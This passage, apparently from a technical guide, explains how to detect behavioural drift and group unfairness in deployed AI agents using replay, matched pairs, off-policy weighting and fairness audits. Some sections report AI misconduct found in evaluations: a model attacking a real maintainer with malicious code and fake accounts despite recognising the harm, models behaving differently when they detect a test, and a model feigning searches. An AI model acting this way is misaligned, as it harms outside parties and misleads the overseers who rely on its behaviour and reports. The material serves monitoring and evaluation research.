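The share of discovered differences that passed the check on new answers ranged from none to about 85%, depending on the size of the change and whether the prompts touched on it. Because there is no general rate, a team that skipped the check would not know how many of its discovered differences were real.

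In the edited model, such a search revealed a change that barely showed in the scores on a yes-or-no personality test. The model's free-text answers began drifting toward Belarus, Albania and the USSR. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania.

A described difference can pass this test and still be unimportant or partly wrong. Pope and colleagues point out that the descriptions often bundle several differences together, and a judge might recognize a version by its tone alone. Two refund agents could be easy to tell apart even if they approved the same claims, so the shop would have to compare their decisions as well as their messages. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) separately measures how often a described behavior appears in new answers and how often the description then identifies the right version. A behavior can be a reliable sign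 of the new version but be so rare that it affects very few customers.

### What slice monitoring needs and misses

DriftInspector and SHIFT require data on whether each decision was right. For refund decisions, that information comes late, and it may never come for refused claims. The shop could instead apply DriftInspector's formulas to approval rates, counting approvals as positive and all other decisions as negative, but it would still have to audit some decisions to find out whether a change was an improvement.

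DriftInspector also fixes its list of slices at training time. It could find the problem with Enron's automated emails because "date" and "schedule" were already common enough in the early emails. If the automated emails had introduced a new word, DriftInspector would have had no slice for it. A shop that starts selling a new type of product would also have no slice for it. The shop can regularly rebuild the list from both windows, but a new kind of request has no past accuracy for comparison, so somebody has to judge the decisions on those requests directly.

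Rare slices remain hard to monitor even with a complete list. If a slice makes up 0.1% of requests, the shop needs about 125,000 requests per period to collect the 125 cases that the earlier calculation requires. A longer period would provide enough cases, but the agent might mistreat those customers for months before an alarm. The shop could instead monitor a few slices, chosen in advance because errors there would do the most harm. With only ten slices, the Bonferroni threshold is about 2.8, and detecting a decline as severe as the Spanish one takes about 49 cases per period.

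Opposite changes can still cancel out inside a slice, for example if the agent gets worse at Spanish claims from new customers and better at those from returning ones. DriftInspector can catch this if the narrower slices are large enough and the shop records whether a customer is new. If the affected claims differ only in a way the shop does not record, finding the change requires comparing individual decisions.

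## Counterfactual comparisons: replay, matched pairs and estimated outcomes

Per-slice monitoring misses a change that is unrelated to any recorded feature of the requests. A counterfactual comparison can still detect such a change because it compares the same request under two conditions. The shop can vary the agent's version, a feature of the request or the action taken, and each comparison helps answer a different question.

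### What would the old version have done with this case?

In shadow running, two versions of an agent receive the same live request, but only one acts on it. Teams mostly use this before a release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a deployment sequence in which the new version logs what it would have done while the existing system stays in control. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests the same precaution for high-risk uses in medicine. To detect drift, the shop can reverse the roles by running January's version in shadow while the current agent handles October's requests.

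Let π be January's policy and π′ the current one. Both receive the same requests and the shop scores both by the same rule, so the difference between their totals is

M′ − M = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ [π′(a | x) − π(a | x)] v(x, a)

If the policies are identical, this difference is zero for any mix of requests. A holiday rush cannot create a difference, but it can change the size of an existing one by changing how many affected requests arrive.

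Shadow running detects changes only in parts that the two versions do not share. If both call the same fraud-scoring service and that service recalibrates its scores, both may start refusing the same customers, and the comparison will show no difference. The shop can find this change by replaying January's requests through the current agent twice, once with the fraud scores recorded in January and once with fresh ones. Any difference beyond the noise floor comes from the service.

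Replay can also work after the provider has withdrawn the old version, because the shop can compare the January decisions it has on file with the current agent's decisions on the same requests. But the shop has only one old decision per request, so it cannot measure the old version's noise floor and has to assume it was similar to the current version's.

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale, but to forecast how new models would behave rather than to detect drift. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut recorded conversations off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared these forecasts with the rates after release. For kinds of forbidden content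 whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Replay was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as replay. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

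To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the source of the conversations matched real use, so any large discrepancy had to come from the replay setup. Differences between that setup and real use explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The shop can run the same check by replaying its current agent on last week's requests. If the replayed decisions differ from the live ones more often than the noise floor allows, the replay is faulty.

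The same study also suggests that a monitor should check for changes between releases as well as at them. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, although the largest changes came between deployments. OpenAI edited system prompts during this time, and users' requests also changed, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the variation was behavioral drift.

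### When the recorded tool results no longer apply

Unlike a chat model's next reply, an agent's next step often depends on information from outside the conversation. Suppose January's agent looked up an order and approved the refund, but the current agent, when replayed on the same case, asks for a photo first. The record contains no photo, and nobody knows whether the customer would have sent one. Everything later in the record followed from an action the current agent did not take. Shadow running has the same problem, because the shadow version cannot write to the customer.

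One way around this is to replay the recorded history step by step. At each step, the shop shows the current agent everything that had happened so far, records what it would do next, and moves on to the next recorded step whatever the agent answers. This takes few resources because no tool has to run, and it shows exactly where the two versions' decisions differ.

However, a low disagreement rate per step can mean a much higher rate over full runs. If the versions choose the same action 95% of the time at each of ten steps, step-by-step replay shows 5% disagreement, but about 40% of full runs would leave the recorded path at some point. Comparisons after that point cover situations the current agent would not have reached, and they do not show whether the new path ends in the same refund decision. OpenAI similarly says that safeguards for long-running models have to consider what a sequence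 of actions is leading to, not just whether each action is allowed.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a record stops applying. Two Qwen models with 4 and 14 billion parameters tried to fix real bugs in software projects. Gonuguntla stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment by executing the same commands again, and let either the same model or the other one continue. The table shows what share of the remaining recorded steps came before the first different action:

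| Original model | Point of the switch | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Smaller | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Larger | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Larger | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, more than 90% of the recorded steps no longer applied. The figures for the same model give the noise floor, which was very high for the smaller model, even at temperature zero. Gonuguntla attributes that high noise floor to how the server stored and processed the smaller model's weights.

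A refund agent would probably stay closer to its record, because most successive versions of one agent differ less than two models of different sizes, and because Gonuguntla counted any change in a command's text as a departure, even if the command did the same thing. There is little evidence on final results, because the models fixed at most 3% of the bugs. Gonuguntla tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's recorded run on the same bug. The predictions missed all three successes that occurred and included two that did not occur.

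The alternative is a full rerun, in which the other version works from start to finish in an environment that responds to its actions. The environment has to match the original moment, so the order database must show October's stock and the customer's history as of that day. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores saved copies of a simulator's complete state, including facts hidden from the agent, which allows a fair comparison of two actions from the same point. A shop can save its database this way, but a simulation still has to guess hidden facts about the customer's situation, such as whether the mug was really broken and whether its owner would have bothered to photograph it.

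Systematic errors in the environment matter more than random ones. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) added random errors to the replayed steps of software agents. Performance declined gradually, and averaging two reruns recovered a little of the loss. According to the paper, averaging cannot generally remove a systematic error. For example, if the shop's simulated customers always send a photo at once, every rerun will make a version that asks for photos look better than it is.

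Williams and colleagues simulated the tools with a language model. They used about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a judge model guess which of two continuations was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A realistic-looking fraud score can still be wrong, so the shop would also need to check that the current agent makes the same decisions in the simulation as it did live. The researchers did a similar check and found that the same model misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real runs.

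Recorded cases also go out of date. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that users and tools keep changing, so a version that passed on an earlier workload may fail on the current one. Williams and colleagues measured the effect by replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. OpenAI notes that the old conversations did worst at predicting technical and agentic misbehavior, the kind that matters most here.

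### What would the agent have done if one feature were different?

Replay varies the agent and keeps the case fixed. A matched pair does the reverse, giving the same agent two cases that differ in one feature, such as two refund requests that are identical except for the customer's name. For request i with name A or name B, the per-pair effect is

τᵢ = π(approve | xᵢ, A) − π(approve | xᵢ, B)

The average of τᵢ over many requests shows whether the agent favors one name overall, but effects of opposite sign cancel out. If the agent approves electronics claims 10 percentage points more often under name A and clothing claims 10 percentage points less often, and the test has equal numbers of each, the average is zero even though the name affects every request.

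Positive and negative effects do not cancel in the average of τᵢ². The shop can estimate this average with the formula that separates drift from noise, by running each member of the pair several times and subtracting the mean noise floor from the disagreement within pairs. In this example the excess is only 1 percentage point, since 0.1² = 0.01, so the test needs many pairs or many runs. If the shop suspects that the type of item matters, averaging τᵢ separately for electronics and clothing is more efficient.

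To detect drift, the shop repeats the same pairs every month and tracks how the effects change. Suppose that half of its customers have names like A and half have names like B, and that the agent approves 80% of requests from each group in January. In October it approves 88% from the first group and 72% from the second, so the overall approval rate is still 80%. Separate rates for each group would show the gap, but it might have arisen because the groups started sending different requests. If the average per-pair effect has also moved from zero to 16 percentage points, the agent is responding to the names. The shop can make this comparison using the old version's test results, without keeping a copy of that version.

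Changing only the name in a request shows the shop whether the agent responds to the name. The agent receives only text, so the change is precise, and any difference in its decisions beyond noise is a response to the name. The reason for that response is harder to identify, because a name can suggest sex, ethnicity, age or class, or may simply be rare. Using many names for each group reduces the effect of rare names but doesn't separate ethnicity from class. The edit may also make the request inconsistent. If "Maria Lopez" writes from an address that begins "john.smith", the agent may treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud.

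A name swap can also miss unequal treatment. If the agent begins to refuse claims written in imperfect English, immigrants will lose refunds, but swapping the names on fluent requests will show no effect. This result shows only that the agent ignores the name on these requests. The shop could change the writing style as well, but the test would then measure the combined effect of name and style. Audits of hiring and lending systems face the same choice.

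The same method works on facts in an agent's history. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its work from just before this attack. They added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it directly about the target.

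After about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 added facts. Only adding a section that told it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm. These results come from one unusual incident, but they are a good reason for the shop to compare what its agent does with each request in a pair, rather than ask the agent whether a name would matter.

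### What outcome would another action have had?

Replay may show that January's version would have escalated a claim that the current agent approved, but not how the escalated claim would have turned out. Inverse-probability weighting estimates this from the outcomes of other requests. It relies on the agent's randomness, which sometimes leads it to take different actions on similar requests. The estimated average outcome for January's policy π, based on n decisions that the current policy π′ made, is

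V = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π′(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action the current agent took on request i, and yᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 if the customer did not complain within a month and 0 if they did. The ratio gives more weight to actions that January's version would have taken more often than the current agent does.

For example, the current agent approves 80 of 100 similar requests and escalates 20. January's version would have approved 40% and escalated 60%:

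| Action | Requests | Good outcomes | Weight | Weighted good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 80 | 72 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 36 |
| Escalate | 20 | 12 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | | 72 |

The current agent had good outcomes in 84% of cases, and January's version would have had them in an estimated 72%. The 72% matches the average of the success rates for approvals (90%) and escalations (60%), weighted by January's proportions of each.

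Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If two more of the 20 escalated requests had ended well, the estimate would have risen by 6 points, compared with 1 point for two more successes among the approvals. The 100 weighted requests are about as informative as 50 unweighted ones. If the current agent had escalated only one request in 100, that request would have had a weight of 60, and its outcome alone would have changed the estimate by 60 points.

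If the current agent never escalates, the method fails. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states that an unbiased estimate requires the recorded policy to sometimes take every action that the evaluated policy might take. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the estimate otherwise falls short by exactly the outcomes of the missing actions. If the current agent approved all 100 requests and 90 ended well, each would have a weight of 0.4 and the estimate would be 36%. The missing 36 points are the successes that January's version would have achieved by escalating. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n, a common way to stabilize the estimate, would give 90%, which is also wrong.

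This is a serious weakness for drift detection, because the largest possible change in a decision is from never taking an action to always taking it, and the earlier records then contain no information about that action. The problem is worse for agents that run with little randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives the example of a system that always puts three items in the same order, which leaves no data on the other five possible orders. Analysts often exclude or cap extreme weights, but *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this usually changes the population that the estimate describes. The shop would get a stable estimate for requests on which the versions behave similarly, which are the requests it is least worried about.

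The weight for a run with several steps is the product of the weights for each step. If January's version was twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the run's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The weights vary far more in real agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used runs from one agent to estimate how well others would do at tasks such as online shopping. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. In five of six settings, basic weighting tended to rank the better agents lower.

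The paper's own method trains a simulator on the recorded runs and lets the new agent act in it. Its ranking of policies correlated positively with the true ranking in all six settings, averaging 0.82. But most settings had only five policies, all the same agent with an increasing share of random actions. Telling these apart is probably much easier than detecting a subtle drift.

A simpler solution is to weight only a few discrete decisions and ignore the wording of the agent's messages. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for an AI health coach, considering only which tool it used and whether it answered briefly or in detail. Always using a tool had the highest estimated score on their combined measure, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But practical results and satisfaction were both worse for users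 with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities.

This is a clear example of an average hiding harm to one group, but the evidence is very weak because the pilot had only seven users in four groups and the uncertainty ranges for the two policies overlap. Never using a tool also scored higher on the study's unweighted measure of practical results, so the ranking depended on how the researchers combined the scores. The shop could use the same approach, with far more data, for the final choice to approve, refuse or escalate.

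### When decisions change the outcomes used to judge them

Refused claims have no recorded outcome, because no parcel comes back. A different problem arises when the outcome is recorded but the agent's action has changed it. Suppose the refund agent asks for a photo from customers it flags as possibly dishonest. Dishonest customers give up and honest ones send the photo, so nearly all of the completed claims in this group are honest. The agent then appears to flag customers too readily, even if its flags were justified.

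*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in medicine. Its example is an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians who trust it schedule early follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk. If the appointments prevent readmissions, correct warnings look like false alarms. Comparing only patients who received the same treatment does not solve this, because clinicians chose the treatment partly based on the prediction.

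In simulations, Feng and colleagues made the algorithm less accurate from a known date, for all patients or for a subgroup of 35–40%. A monitor that did not account for the effect of treatment raised the alarm fastest when the decline affected everyone, but was one of the slowest in some other settings. It was fast in the first case partly because its measure had already dropped when clinicians began to use the algorithm. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the bias if the chance of each treatment is known, or if analysts can estimate it from everything that influenced the clinicians. But the weights become extreme when clinicians nearly always follow the algorithm, which they are more likely to do if it is accurate.

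Assigning treatments at random makes the probability of each treatment known. In the simulations, this sped up detection when the change affected the treatment that clinicians rarely chose and slowed it when the change affected the usual one. The most sensitive monitor that accounted for treatment checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of several subgroups. It needed no weights, but it requires a predicted probability for each case, which an agent that only approves, refuses or escalates does not supply. The refund shop could instead skip the photo request for a small random share of distrusted customers and see how many of their claims turn out to be false.

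### Randomized live comparison

The most direct way to estimate a version's causal effect is to randomly assign live requests to the two versions, let both act and compare their average outcomes. The tools and customers are real, and the method works even if one version takes actions the other never does. For safety-critical systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends shadow running first, because in a live comparison customers bear the consequences of a bad version.

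To watch for drift, the shop could keep January's version running on a small random share of requests, if the provider still offers it. As with shadow running, a change in a shared tool would affect both versions, so comparing them might not reveal it.

A randomized comparison gives an average, so opposite effects can cancel out here too. The shop has to break down the results by group to see who was affected. With half of the requests going to each version, detecting the 30-point decline on Spanish requests would take about 2,900 requests across all languages. Each request goes to only one version, so the comparison can't show which individual decisions would have been different.

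The shop can get both kinds of information by running both versions on every request and choosing at random which decision to carry out. When the versions agree on a one-step decision, the choice makes no difference, so the whole effect comes from the requests on which they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of requests, an overall difference of 0.6 points becomes 12 points among those requests, which is much easier to detect. For an agent that takes several steps, this is only an approximation, because the versions may agree at first and disagree later.

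### When an agent recognizes a test

An agent may behave differently in matched pairs and simulated reruns if it recognizes them as tests. The test results could then remain stable while the agent's decisions on real customers change. The results could also change because the agent has become better at recognizing tests, even if its decision policy is the same.

In AISI's investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often they tried to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so the researchers could not tell how much of the decline was a real improvement.

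Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internal states linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three slightly older models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company reported little about how those choices changed. Monitoring results can't be corrected without that information.

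Recorded real cases reduce the problem because they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labeled replayed ChatGPT conversations as evaluations about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional tests. References to being tested were also about as rare in the tested model's reasoning during replay as during real use.

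These figures come from chat, where a replay needs only one new reply. An agent may still notice that the tools around a real case are simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues continued the recorded July incident with simulated tools, they left out GPT-6 Astra's results because the model recognized the simulation too often. For the refund agent, shadow running offers the best protection against this up to the first action that would affect a customer, because the request and the lookup tools are real.

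## Fairness audits of systems in use

Matched pairs of requests that differ only in a name show how an agent responds to that name. Fairness auditors often study the whole difference between groups, including any part due to the kinds of requests each group sends. Their methods can also reveal drift that affects only one group. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers and single LLM answers, so the numbers may not hold for agents.

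### Equal approval rates, unequal errors

Auditors usually compare groups on one or more of these measures:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's cases that get the favorable decision, such as the share of refund requests the agent approves.
- The false-positive rate is the share of invalid claims that the agent approves.
- The false-negative rate is the share of valid claims that it does not approve.
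- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies. If a fraud-scoring tool rates some claims as 90% likely to be valid, about 90% of them should turn out to be valid in every group.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard names for some of these comparisons. Statistical parity means equal selection rates, equality of opportunity means equal approval rates among valid claims, and predictive equality means equal approval rates among invalid claims.

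A system can satisfy one of these and badly fail the others. Suppose that the refund agent decides 1,000 requests in each of two languages:

| | Valid claims approved | Invalid claims approved | All claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 780 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Spanish | 680 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 800 of 1,000 |

The agent approves 80% of claims in each language. But it rejects 15% of valid Spanish claims, compared with 2.5% of valid English ones, and approves 60% of invalid Spanish claims, compared with 10% of invalid English ones. If it had handled both languages equally well in January and reached these figures in October, the approval rate would have stayed at 80% overall and in each language. Accuracy would have fallen from 96% to 86%, but the shop would discover this only by checking a sample of the agent's decisions, including refusals.

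The measures can also conflict. Suppose that 90% of one group's claims are valid and 70% of another's, and that the agent approves 95% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones in both groups. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it approves 87.5% of the first group's claims and 72.5% of the second's. As long as it approves valid claims more often than invalid ones, it can't equalize the approval rates without making the error rates unequal.

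### Face classifiers before and after an audit

A well-known audit of this kind tested software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, ran three commercial products on official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the share of faces that each product got wrong:

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
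|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. Its other figures fit only if the error rate is the share of each group's faces that the software misclassified, so the paper seems to have swapped the names of two measures.)

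Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but 61–72% of the errors. An overall accuracy of 88–94% gave no hint of this.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Given the group's share of the photos, its improvement accounts for roughly half or more of each company's overall gain.

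The overall figure moved this much only because Buolamwini and Gebru had balanced their photos. In IJB-A, a US government collection of face photos, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the subjects, so the same improvement in that group would have changed the overall figure by only 0.8 to 1.3 points. A decline of the same size would be just as easy to overlook.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. These error rates suggest that publicity prompted the three companies in the first audit to improve, but neither Amazon nor Kairos had earlier results on these photos, so their software may have been improving too. The three audited companies also knew what the test looked like, and some of their gains might not carry over to less formal photos.

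### Fairness gerrymandering

In Gender Shades, each product made more errors on women and on darker-skinned people, so a breakdown by either attribute would have revealed part of the problem. Sometimes it reveals nothing. Suppose that the refund agent receives equal numbers of requests from four kinds of customer and approves them at these rates:

| | New customers | Returning customers | All customers |
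|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Spanish | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Both languages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Two of the four combinations of language and customer history have approval rates 30 points below the other two, although the agent looks fair on each attribute separately. If every combination had an 80% approval rate in January, the changes since then have offset each other, and a monitor with separate charts for language and history would miss them. Kearns and colleagues analyze this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017).

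Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. With k attributes of two values each, there are 3ᵏ − 1 possible groups, because each attribute can be set to either value or left open. Ten attributes give 59,048 groups and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The automatic slice searches described earlier reduce the list by skipping small groups.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group, without listing them all, is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning. This means finding a rule that predicts something a little better than guessing, even if no rule predicts it perfectly. The connection is easy to see when the agent approves half of all requests and refuses the rest. If a group makes up a share w of the requests and its approval rate is ½ + δ, consider the rule that the agent approves everyone in the group and refuses everyone else. This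 rule is right with probability

½ + 2wδ

For a group with 10% of the requests and an 80% approval rate, that is 56%. An auditor can therefore train an ordinary model to predict the agent's decisions from customers' attributes, then check which customers the model singles out. To look for drift, the shop could train the model to predict which decisions changed in a replay.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that no efficient method can be expected to find the worst group in every case, but that standard machine-learning methods often work in practice. It also reports later evidence that common methods for making classifiers fair often succeed on each attribute separately but leave large disparities for combinations of attributes. Small groups are hard for any search to find. If the group in the example made up 1% of requests instead of 10%,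 the rule would be right only 50.6% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Overall calibration, like an overall approval rate, can hide differences between groups. Suppose a fraud-scoring tool rates 1,000 claims as 90% likely to be valid, and 900 of them are. Of the 1,000 claims, 800 are in English, and 784 of those are valid. The other 200 are in Spanish, and only 116 of those are valid. The score is right on average, but it is too low for the English claims, 98% of which are valid, and too high for the Spanish claims, 58% of which are valid.

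Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Their standard, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. If f(x) is the predicted probability for case x and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then for every group S and every predicted value v,

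|E[y − v | x ∈ S, f(x) = v]| ≤ ε

apart from a small exempted share of each group. Here E means the average and ε is the tolerance.

A multicalibrated predictor always exists if the groups are large enough, and it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. But verifying multicalibration on live decisions takes a lot of data. With 1,000 groups and ten score bands, an auditor has 10,000 averages to check. If a group sends 1% of requests and its scores are spread evenly over the bands, collecting 100 cases per band takes 100,000 requests with known correct answers. At a true rate of 90%, each average would still have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

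The refund agent does not output predicted probabilities, so multicalibration is mainly useful for checking a tool the agent relies on. For example, if the agent approves every claim that the fraud tool rates above 85% and the tool becomes less well calibrated for one group, that group's outcomes would change even though the agent's instructions had not.

### Auditing by betting

Testing one fairness gap repeatedly causes false alarms, just as testing many slices does. A company that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on each of 20 separate batches has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

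Chugg and colleagues replace the repeated tests with a wager. An imaginary skeptic starts with $1 and bets that the system favors one group. Each round uses one decision from each group, and the skeptic's wealth K changes as follows:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(Yₜ − Y′ₜ)]

Yₜ is 1 if the agent approves the request from the first group and 0 if it does not, and Y′ₜ is defined the same way for the second group. The skeptic chooses the stake λₜ before seeing the two decisions. With a stake of 0.4, the skeptic's wealth rises by 40% if the agent approves only the first group's request and falls by 40% if it approves only the second's. If both requests get the same decision, wealth stays the same.

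When the two approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so the skeptic's expected wealth stays at $1 under any strategy. The auditor declares the system unfair if wealth ever reaches $20. In a fair system this happens at most 5% of the time. If the chance were higher, a skeptic who stopped at $20 would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game where wealth can't go below zero. The 5% limit holds no matter when or how often the auditor checks, so the auditor can check after every decision and stop as soon as wealth reaches $20.

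Suppose the agent approves 88% of requests from one group and 72% from the other. With a constant stake of 0.4, wealth grows by about 4% per round and typically reaches $20 after about 77 rounds. The real method takes longer because it starts with a stake of zero and learns from the results which way to bet. The expected number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap, so halving the gap at least quadruples that number.

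Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. It nearly always found unfairness sooner than a standard test with the same false-alarm rate. They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the method again did better than a standard test corrected for repeated checks.

The method tolerates changes in both the model and the population, but it guarantees detection only if the gap opens and stays open. A gap that lasts a few weeks might not trigger an alarm. Detection may also be slow after a long fair period. Chugg and colleagues conclude that past data slows the test by at most a constant factor, but their bound applies that factor to the whole history, so it allows a delay proportional to how long the system was fair. The formula also adjusts the stake by smaller amounts as the record grows. The shop could restart the wager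 every month, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

The basic wager tests for a gap in approval rates rather than a change in that gap. If the rates have always differed by 5 points because the groups send different requests, it will eventually raise an alarm without any drift. The shop can instead set a tolerated gap. The skeptic then splits the money between two wagers, one in each direction, and needs either one to return $40 for every $1 staked on it. Another option is to replay January's requests and bet on the difference between January's decisions and the current agent's. That would detect a change in the approval rate on those requests, but not individual changes that cancel out.

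Outside auditors often can't see live traffic. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) covers auditors who instead send cases from a fixed pool to a deployed classifier, one at a time, until they can decide whether it is within a fairness tolerance. Some systems reveal scores as well as decisions. According to the paper, a test of the scores is only a proxy for a test of the decisions, because groups can differ in one and not the other.

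### Audits of language models in hiring

The most direct evidence on how group gaps change between model versions comes from hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 LLMs the same 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the US. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether they had a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

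GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White-sounding names. Nine favored Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. An employer that upgraded from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, another of OpenAI's smaller models, would have switched from favoring White-sounding names to favoring Black-sounding names by 0.61 points. Upgrading again to GPT-5.4-mini would have reduced that gap to 0.14 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

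The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with complete data favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how models are trained after their initial training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison between generations includes only one older model, from 2023.

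Their counts also show that an average gap can hide many individual differences. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2%, five times its net gap of 3.01 points. Some of these differences must be responses to particular names, but others may be noise, because Gao and colleagues relied on a temperature of zero instead of repeated runs.

A study with a different design found the opposite result for sex. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five LLMs estimated a salary for each version, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

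Besides the name, these versions differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male résumés and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested, but the male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in only four. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

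Both studies can be right, because a model might invite women to interviews slightly more often and still suggest lower salaries for them. The earlier studies that Keita and colleagues review also disagree. In one, a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men, a pattern that separate averages for race and sex could hide. In another, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when realistic details about the job were added, and interview rates then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

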